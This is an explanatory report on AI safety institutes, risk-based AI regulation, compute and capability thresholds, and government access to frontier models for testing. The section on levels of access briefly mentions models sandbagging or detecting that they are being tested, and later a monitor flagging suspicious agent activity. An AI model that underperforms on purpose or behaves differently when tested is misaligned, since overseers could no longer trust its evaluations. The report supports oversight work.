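# AI safety institutes and risk-based AI regulation: what oversight bodies do and what they need

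## What AI safety institutes and risk-based regulators are

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through two kinds of public body. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without regulatory powers. A regulator enforces legal duties, and can demand information from companies and punish those that break the rules. AI laws are often risk-based, meaning roughly that they put heavier duties on developers whose products could do more harm. At the national level, the UK and the US have relied mostly on institutes to monitor the most capable models, while the European Union has given that job to a regulator, the AI Office.

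A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Its behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data, not from line-by-line instructions, and even its developer finds out what a new model can do largely by trying it. A developer may build a chatbot on a model, and other firms may build the same model into search engines, coding tools or medical software. Policymakers call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time frontier models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer's safeguards can stop it from doing. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether users can trick it into giving instructions it should refuse to give.

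### Why governments wanted their own knowledge

Before 2023, governments learned about the most capable AI models largely from the companies that built them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained why the UK wanted to change this in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first AI safety institute. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

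The practical complaint was that developers tested their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, also require people who know which details are dangerous, and states guard those details closely. Ministers wanted evidence for policy too, since they could hardly write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand. They also saw room for a go-between, because competition law and worries about intellectual property kept rival firms from sharing what they knew about risks.

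Of these reasons, only the need for secrets strictly requires a state. Universities and charities can test models too, and a few non-profit groups began doing so in late 2022 and early 2023. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) argues that independent groups alone could not keep up with industry. Government brought money and staff, and probably more leverage when asking companies for access.

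The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a system. The institute would also not declare any system "safe", because evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to prove that its safeguards worked.

### How the first institutes arose

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to concentrate government work on the most advanced models. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister announced that an AI Safety Institute would take over as a more permanent body, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

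The announcement came days before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Taskforce staff demonstrated the capabilities of current models to the delegates, whose governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. According to the ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2023), the declaration set out a first shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks and committed the countries to build a common scientific evidence base. It highlighted deliberate misuse and loss of human control, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration was a statement of intent and did not require any company to submit a model for testing.

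The US announced its own institute at about the same time. It followed a presidential executive order on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The government placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada, Singapore and France set up or adapted comparable bodies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of institutes.

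In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues called the UK, US and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and found that they shared three traits. They were technical government bodies built around specialists, they worked on the safety of advanced AI while other departments handled the rest of AI policy, and they had no regulatory powers. The researchers saw the lack of regulatory powers as an advantage. An agency with power over companies has to follow procedures to show that it treats them fairly, and it also faces political fights. A small expert body without either burden could keep pace with a field that changes much faster than most areas of policy.

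The first institutes worked on research, standards and cooperation. Their research was empirical and closely tied to practical decisions. The UK institute, for example, explored safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing standards, where experts identify good practice and write guidelines, from setting them, where an organisation turns guidelines into working and often enforceable rules. The first institutes mostly developed standards. The US institute drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. The institutes also linked governments, companies and researchers. The UK institute housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

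Evaluations were central to the institutes' work. Research improves the tests, standards let others repeat them in the same way, and governments that use the same tests can compare results. In 2024, though, much of this work was still at the planning stage. Only the UK had published significant evaluation work. The US had the most detailed plans, and Japan had said it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' results.

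That account is now out of date. By the end of 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its then director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*. The UK institute, the US institute and the international network have also all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower remit, and the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, a change that Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

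The UK and US institutes have been renamed but still lack regulatory power. The UK institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The US centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

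### What risk-based regulation means

Regulators in several countries took up risk-based regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, before there were any laws on AI, and Britain was among the most enthusiastic. Hutter (2005), in *The Attractions of Risk-based Regulation*, traces part of its appeal to the politics of the time. Critics accused regulators of burdening industry and wasting public money, and regulators needed a way to justify where they spent their time. Risk assessment suited this purpose well because it came from the business world and looked objective. Hutter also warns that the term covers practices ranging from a whole philosophy of government to a few tools adopted piecemeal by an agency. Two of its meanings matter for AI, and people often confuse them.

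In one meaning of "risk-based", duties rise with risk. Hutter's example is the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator of workplace safety, which set out its approach in a 1988 document on nuclear power stations. It expected employers to spend proportionately more on reducing higher risks, while a very small risk might not be worth spending anything on. The EU AI Act follows the same idea, with tiers of duties that grow heavier with the potential for harm.

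In the other meaning, regulators concentrate their own effort on the most serious risks to their objectives. Baldwin and Black (2016) give this as the core proposal of risk-based regulation. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, rated how likely a problem was and how much damage it would do. It combined the two ratings into a score, which it used to set priorities and help decide where its resources should go.

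A government can base its rules on risk without basing its enforcement on risk, or the other way round. A food authority could hold every restaurant to one hygiene code but send its inspectors mostly to kitchens with bad records. A legislature could write much stricter rules for dangerous products but leave enforcement to an agency that visits every factory once a year. We can therefore infer little from an AI law's carefully graded duties about whether its regulator will look hardest at the most dangerous models.

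Risk-based regulators work in a fairly standard way. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes a regulator that first sets its objectives and decides how much risk to them it will tolerate. It then gives each firm a score or rank based on the danger inherent in its business and how well its managers control that danger. In principle, the regulator assigns inspectors and enforcement staff according to these results. It starts from risks rather than rules because no agency can enforce every rule against every firm all the time. All regulators therefore have to choose what to enforce, and a risk-based system makes those choices openly.

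The scores can look more reliable than they are. Black and Baldwin distinguish between fields with many incidents, where regulators can estimate probabilities from data, and fields where the feared events are rare or nobody can meaningfully estimate their probability. Frontier AI belongs mostly in the second group. Officials can count cases of fraud committed with AI tools, but they have no series of past cases for estimating the probability of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an AI system. Better data also would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Hutter notes that this is essentially a political decision, which can be easy to miss when the result is a number.

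Hutter suspected in 2005 that a major disaster would be the real test of these models and would bring their limits into serious question. After the banking crisis of 2007 to 2009, many people concluded that risk-based supervision, at least in the UK, had failed to protect the public. Black and Baldwin argued that regulators should combine the approach with other methods and keep revising it, rather than abandon it. That means detecting bad behaviour, developing tools to deal with it, enforcing them, assessing whether they worked and then changing them. In a fast-moving industry, a regulator that scores firms once and trusts the scores will soon misdirect its attention.

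### Knowledge and the power to compel

Risk-based regulation, in either sense, requires someone to know how dangerous a given model is. Governments created AI safety institutes to produce that knowledge. The institutes know about the models but cannot compel their developers to act. That power belongs to regulators, who must acquire the knowledge.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate with institutes partly because refusal could bring tougher measures later. This leverage lasts only as long as companies believe that a law might come. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was an appeal, and the government's own institute cannot require developers to let it see a system before release. The same announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences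 against growing AI risks* (2026), raised the prospect of stronger legal protections through the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regime, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but ministers had yet to settle the details.

The three bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Government decision; a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
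| US CAISSI | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | Government decision after an executive order; part of NIST | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Department of the European Commission, with powers under the EU AI Act | Can request information and apply sanctions |

The EU wants its AI Office to have both regulatory power and expertise. Variengien and Martinet (2024) explain in *AI Safety Institutes* that the Office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions to enforce the EU AI Act, and that its AI safety unit has tasks much like those of a national institute. The Office's remit is also wider than an institute's. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that it has to balance safety against aims such as encouraging innovation and the use of AI.

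A good argument for putting both functions in one body is that the people who test models would help shape and apply the rules, which should make the rules technically sounder. The argument against is that enforcement would absorb a small expert staff and make companies more guarded with them. Araujo and colleagues see merit on both sides but think that in most countries an institute does better to stay out of regulation. They reached that view when the oldest institute was eleven months old and the AI Office had not yet enforced anything, so it is better read as an informed guess than a finding.

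Araujo and colleagues were more convincing about the limits of legal power. Officials with a legal right to information about a model still need engineers who know what to look for. Based on the EU's staff, money and access to leading companies in 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought the EU was unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluation except in partnership with the UK and the US. If they were right, the Office started out as a regulator that depended on institutes abroad for much of its knowledge.

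Any body that oversees advanced AI has to decide which systems to cover, get access to them, test them, judge whether the risk is acceptable and make the developer act on that judgement. Legal power matters most for getting access and making developers act. Technical knowledge matters most for testing, and it informs the judgement about risk but does not settle it. Deciding which systems to cover requires both, because the definition has to be clear enough to write into law and still closely match the systems that are dangerous.

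## Deciding which AI systems are covered

A law or testing programme must define which AI systems it covers. Governments have tried classifying systems by their intended use, and models by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do in tests. The EU AI Act classifies AI products by intended use and general-purpose models by computing power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, uses computing power together with the developer's revenue and spending. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) classifies models using a secret test of hacking ability.

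### Classifying by use

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and most attempts to read people's emotions at work or in school. High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the Act's duties, including risk management, record keeping and human oversight. Some systems carry only transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The European Commission calls everything else minimal risk. This class includes spam filters and most AI in video games, and the Act adds almost no duties for it.

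Most of the difficulty is in deciding which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. The first is through product safety law, which makes an AI system high-risk if it is a regulated product, or the safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's approval before sale. Many medical devices and some industrial machines meet this test. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control.

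Suppose a small firm builds software that ranks job applicants. The software runs on another company's language model, scores CVs and chats with applicants to fill in missing details. The firm first checks the EU AI Act's bans. A feature that inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews would be illegal, because Article 5 bans emotion inference in the workplace and the Commission's 2025 guidance treats recruitment as part of the workplace. Without that feature, the firm next checks product safety law, which does not cover recruitment software. The software falls under Annex III, which lists systems meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

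The firm's last possible exemption is Article 6(3), which covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that converted CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but ranking software would not because it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. The Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. The chat function also brings a transparency duty, so one product can have duties from two classes.

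Classification depends on the software's intended purpose, which regulators determine from the provider's instructions and sales material. Nobody tests the software as part of this procedure. A firm cannot avoid the high-risk category by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms of service while advertising to recruiters, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The vendor also says that an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

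An AI system's classification determines a firm's costs and sometimes whether the firm can use the system at all, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* explains. The Commission's guidelines will help, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The EU has given firms more time by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

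Martin Ebers, a law professor, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act are not based on risk. Legislators fixed the categories in advance, with little empirical evidence. The Act also does not provide for weighing a system's benefits against its dangers. On this view, the same duties apply to a ranking tool that is fairer than the managers it replaces and to one that is far more biased, because both have the same purpose.

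Defenders of the lists can answer that regulators mostly lack the knowledge to assess systems case by case, and that doing so leaves firms unsure what they must do. With a list, the recruitment firm knows its duties before it writes any code. Ebers himself accepts risk-based regulation as the right approach and thinks the Act contains the tools to repair its faults. Article 6(3) exempts harmless systems, and the Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them.

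These tools make it easier to take a system out of the high-risk class than to add one. A provider can claim the exemption itself as soon as its product is ready, if it documents its reasons. A dangerous use missing from the list stays outside the high-risk class until the Commission adds it, and the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding a use outside those areas requires new legislation. Ebers's criticism is therefore strongest for harms that nobody foresaw when the Act passed.

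### Classifying by training compute

A general-purpose model is hard to classify by purpose because it has no single one. A language model used in recruitment software could also write poetry or help someone write malware. The EU therefore classifies models separately from products.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the model's training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, independent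 experts who advise the AI Office.

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10^26, ten times the EU figure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting requirement for developers at that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill that Illinois legislators had passed by June 2026.

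Developers rarely publish their training compute, but anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate it:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. It then makes a backward pass through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, and multiplying this by D gives C.

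Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the US threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach that, its developer would have to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 83 trillion tokens.

The formula needs some care even for ordinary training, because many recent models use only part of their network for each token. For these models, N should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU line. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the line.

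Reinforcement learning causes a bigger error. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems and its developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. If the 200-billion-parameter model generated and learned from 10 trillion tokens, it would use a further 1.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly doubling its total. An estimate based on the original training data would exclude all of these additional operations.

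The legal definitions cover more than the formula does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The preamble to the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly falls under the law, but an outsider cannot use the formula to check the developer's figure.

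Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with relatively little computing. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure for the larger model in the example. A regulator could try to add the teacher's computing to the student's total, but the teacher may belong to another company, or the student's developer may have collected the outputs without permission.

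Computing used to run a model after its release does not count towards either threshold. Developers have learned to get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work alongside copies of itself. A customer with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model than its training compute would suggest, even years after the model was classified.

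It can also be unclear who counts as the developer when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the modifying company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. Its compute total includes the original training run, so a start-up that lightly adjusted a very large downloaded model could arguably count as the developer of a new frontier model.

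### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the two released in June. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

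The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees and was still there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

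The bill defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties depend on the company's size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
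| Large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its risk management is adequate |

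Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the spending test would keep the rules from applying to start-ups. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft required even ordinary frontier developers to have revenue above $50 million, which would have excluded a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell yet. The sponsors had already dropped that requirement for the lowest tier in the July text.

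The higher tiers still have a revenue test, and a developer has to meet it as well as the spending test to enter them. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI in three years but earned only $4 billion would be "large" and would not need a verification organisation, even though it would need one if its revenue were slightly higher and its models were the same. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford an audit but a weak measure of danger, particularly in an industry where investors pay for training long before customers do.

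The bill would allow an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it defines, to raise these thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the conclusion and the reasons for it, and aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

That restriction is odd, because technical progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. If the same ability is still dangerous, the threshold should fall. Raising it makes sense only if society has adapted to the older abilities, for instance because defenders have fixed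 the weaknesses that such models could exploit. In the EU, the Commission can move its threshold up or down.

### Whether compute thresholds are worth having

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute roughly tracks capability, and a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can help check the figure. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small developers without any extra rule. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, exceeding the threshold triggers a duty to notify and an evaluation of the model. They think the results of that evaluation, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards the model needs.

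Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI developer Cohere, reaches the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models regularly beat much larger old ones because developers have found better data and training methods. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and governments gave little scientific justification for the thresholds they chose. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones adjusted to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

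Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker on more than their conclusions suggest. They call compute an imperfect proxy and want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. They answer Hooker by arguing that a filter can be crude as long as something more accurate follows it. This works well for models above the threshold. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to do some paperwork and testing, and then the model drops out of further scrutiny.

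A compute threshold works less well for a dangerous model that falls below it, because the model never gets a closer look. Most of Hooker's examples are of this kind, as are the gaps left by distillation and by computing at the time of use. These cases matter less for a law that has another way to cover a model. Under the EU's law, the Commission can designate a model whatever its training compute. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by compute alone, so Hooker's objection is much more serious for the American bill than for the European law.

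### Classifying by measured capability

An alternative is to test for the dangerous ability itself. President Trump ordered such a system on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

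A developer that thinks its model might qualify can ask the government to determine whether it does. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. If the model is designated, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before selected outside partners receive it. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes the significance of choosing an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

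A capability test avoids most of the problems with a compute threshold. A distilled model that can break into networks as well as its teacher gets the same score, and testers can let a model reason for as long as a determined attacker would. But testers can't run the test until somebody has built the model, and it covers only what they chose to measure. The benchmark in the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

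The agencies' working definition seems to differ from the one in the order. After White House officials met with leading developers in early August, reports described covered models as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". The latter might be wide enough to include biology, but nobody outside the process can tell. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the choice of models among the matters the government had left unclear.

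Officials told developers in August that the testing programme excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). One practical reason to exclude them is that testing before release does most good when the developer can still fix or restrict the model after release, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But the inability to recall these models is also a reason to test them earlier and more thoroughly. Nolan notes that the exclusion covers releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. Those companies would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test anyway.

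The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The extra step would take time, but the NSA would lose little authority because government agencies would still make the final decision.

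Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the classified tests and adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether the government is reviewing them. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Developers would know from a published compute threshold when to come forward, and the government would use the classified tests to determine whether their models are dangerous. The two methods have different weaknesses, so combining them looks better than using either alone.

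It is hard to say how closely practice follows the order. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One could not establish that the programme was fully running. On 6 December VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He also reported that officials had asked developers to pause mathematical work that might help to break encryption. If the report is right, the government oversees more than the written definition describes, because no definition of a covered model would include a line of research.

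### What institutes' test results can add

AI safety institutes can do little to help decide which systems fall into the EU's use-based risk classes. Recruitment software, for example, is high-risk because of its purpose, and no test of its underlying model would change that. The institutes' test results matter where the law refers to what a model can do.

The EU's AI Act already includes benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities among the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. An alert from the Scientific Panel can also lead the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, with access to the model and even its source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The panel could base such an alert on tests published by the UK AI Security Institute, but the Act gives foreign institutes no formal role, so the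 panel's members would have to read the results and find them convincing.

The US order does not require the NSA director to ask for test results from the government's own testing centre before designating a model. The agencies that design the benchmark must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, the agency that houses the centre. But the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about a particular model does not mention NIST. The centre's staff may well take part informally. VandeHei reports that developers told both the centre and the NSA about their progress on encryption.

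In the June draft of the Great American AI Act, Congress came closer to giving the centre a formal role. The centre's director would have recommended changes to the key definitions every year from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act gives the review of thresholds to the Under Secretary, who could use the centre's findings but would not have to. In the UK, no statute defines a frontier model, so the institute chooses which models to test, as far as developers are willing to let it.

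Institutes could help most by testing models just below the legal thresholds. They were set up to study the most advanced models, which are usually above the thresholds already, so another alarming result rarely changes how those models are classified. If a small model matched last year's largest ones on tests of hacking or biology, that would be good evidence that a threshold was too high. The Commission could respond by designating the model or lowering its threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary could only decline to raise the American threshold, and lowering it would take another act of Congress.

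## Getting access to models and learning of incidents

Once an oversight body knows which models it wants to examine, it needs access to them. Leading developers run their most capable models on computers they control, and outsiders normally see only what a developer chooses to sell or publish. A government body can get more access by agreement or legal demand. It also needs to be told when something goes wrong, because tests before release cannot show everything a model will do.

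### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is ordinary use, in which testers send questions to the model through an application programming interface (API), as paying customers do, and read the answers. This shows how the product behaves and whether users can get round its safeguards, but it is a poor way to measure what the model can do. If the model refuses a question about a dangerous virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could answer without its safeguards. That would matter a great deal if somebody stole the model and removed them.

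To measure a model's abilities, testers need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to its evaluation report, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Testing only Fable could badly underestimate the model's abilities, while testing only Mythos would reveal little about whether the public version is safe. Even Mythos keeps some restrictions, and Quartz (2026) reported that its predecessor, Mythos 5, ran with only some of Fable's constraints removed. A full evaluation therefore requires both the public version and one with as few safeguards as the developer can supply.

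The next level of access is to the model's internal reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can reveal that a model suspected it was being tested or did badly on purpose (sandbagging). The written reasoning may leave out part of what led to the answer, so some evaluators also want the activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. Others want the raw scores the model gives each possible next word, which let a tester estimate how likely a rare harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear.

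Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, lets testers check whether a little extra training removes the safeguards or brings out an ability that ordinary questioning did not reveal. Testers who have the model's weights, or parameters, can do this on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch. But each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, so developers have good reason to resist giving this access.

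Testing a model cannot answer some questions about the company that developed it. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions, and old evaluation results can show whether the developer knew about a problem. Interviews with staff can establish why somebody made a decision, which examining the model's weights cannot. On 27 June 2026, for instance, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents (models that act on computers rather than just answer questions). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.

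The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has the most detailed public standard for the access and time that testers need. Under the code, developers should give evaluation teams chains of thought, activations, relevant training data, past results and the model version with the fewest safeguards, each "as appropriate". The code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Developers also may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, since a company that had seen the questions could train its next model to pass. However, the code covers evaluators whom the developer appoints, and it does not give government institutes a right to be appointed.

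### Access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute gets access to models only by agreement, which worked well with the largest American developers until September 2026. It tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

The US centre at NIST has had written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow evaluations before and after release, joint research, and testing in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers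 often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. A voluntary arrangement can thus provide a high level of access, at least while the developer is willing.

President Trump's order of June 2026 added a second voluntary channel, for models with advanced hacking abilities. If a developer asks about such a model and the NSA director designates it as a covered frontier model, the developer and the government agree on conditions for access. The order calls for protection of confidential information and intellectual property, and for precautions against insiders who might leak or steal the model. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The two sides also work together to choose partners, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The developer can then go ahead with the release.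 The order provides no penalty for a company that never asks or that withdraws halfway.

The order's maximum of 30 calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the minimum that the EU code gives as suitable for most tests. A developer that offered two weeks would comply with the order but fall well short of that minimum.

At the White House meeting on 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to the unpublished framework that put the order into practice. Nolan gathered some of its terms from people familiar with the process and from other press reports. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a mixed group of officials runs the review. The government is to keep the models in high-security environments and log access in detail, and even the developer's employees would have limited use of them during the review.

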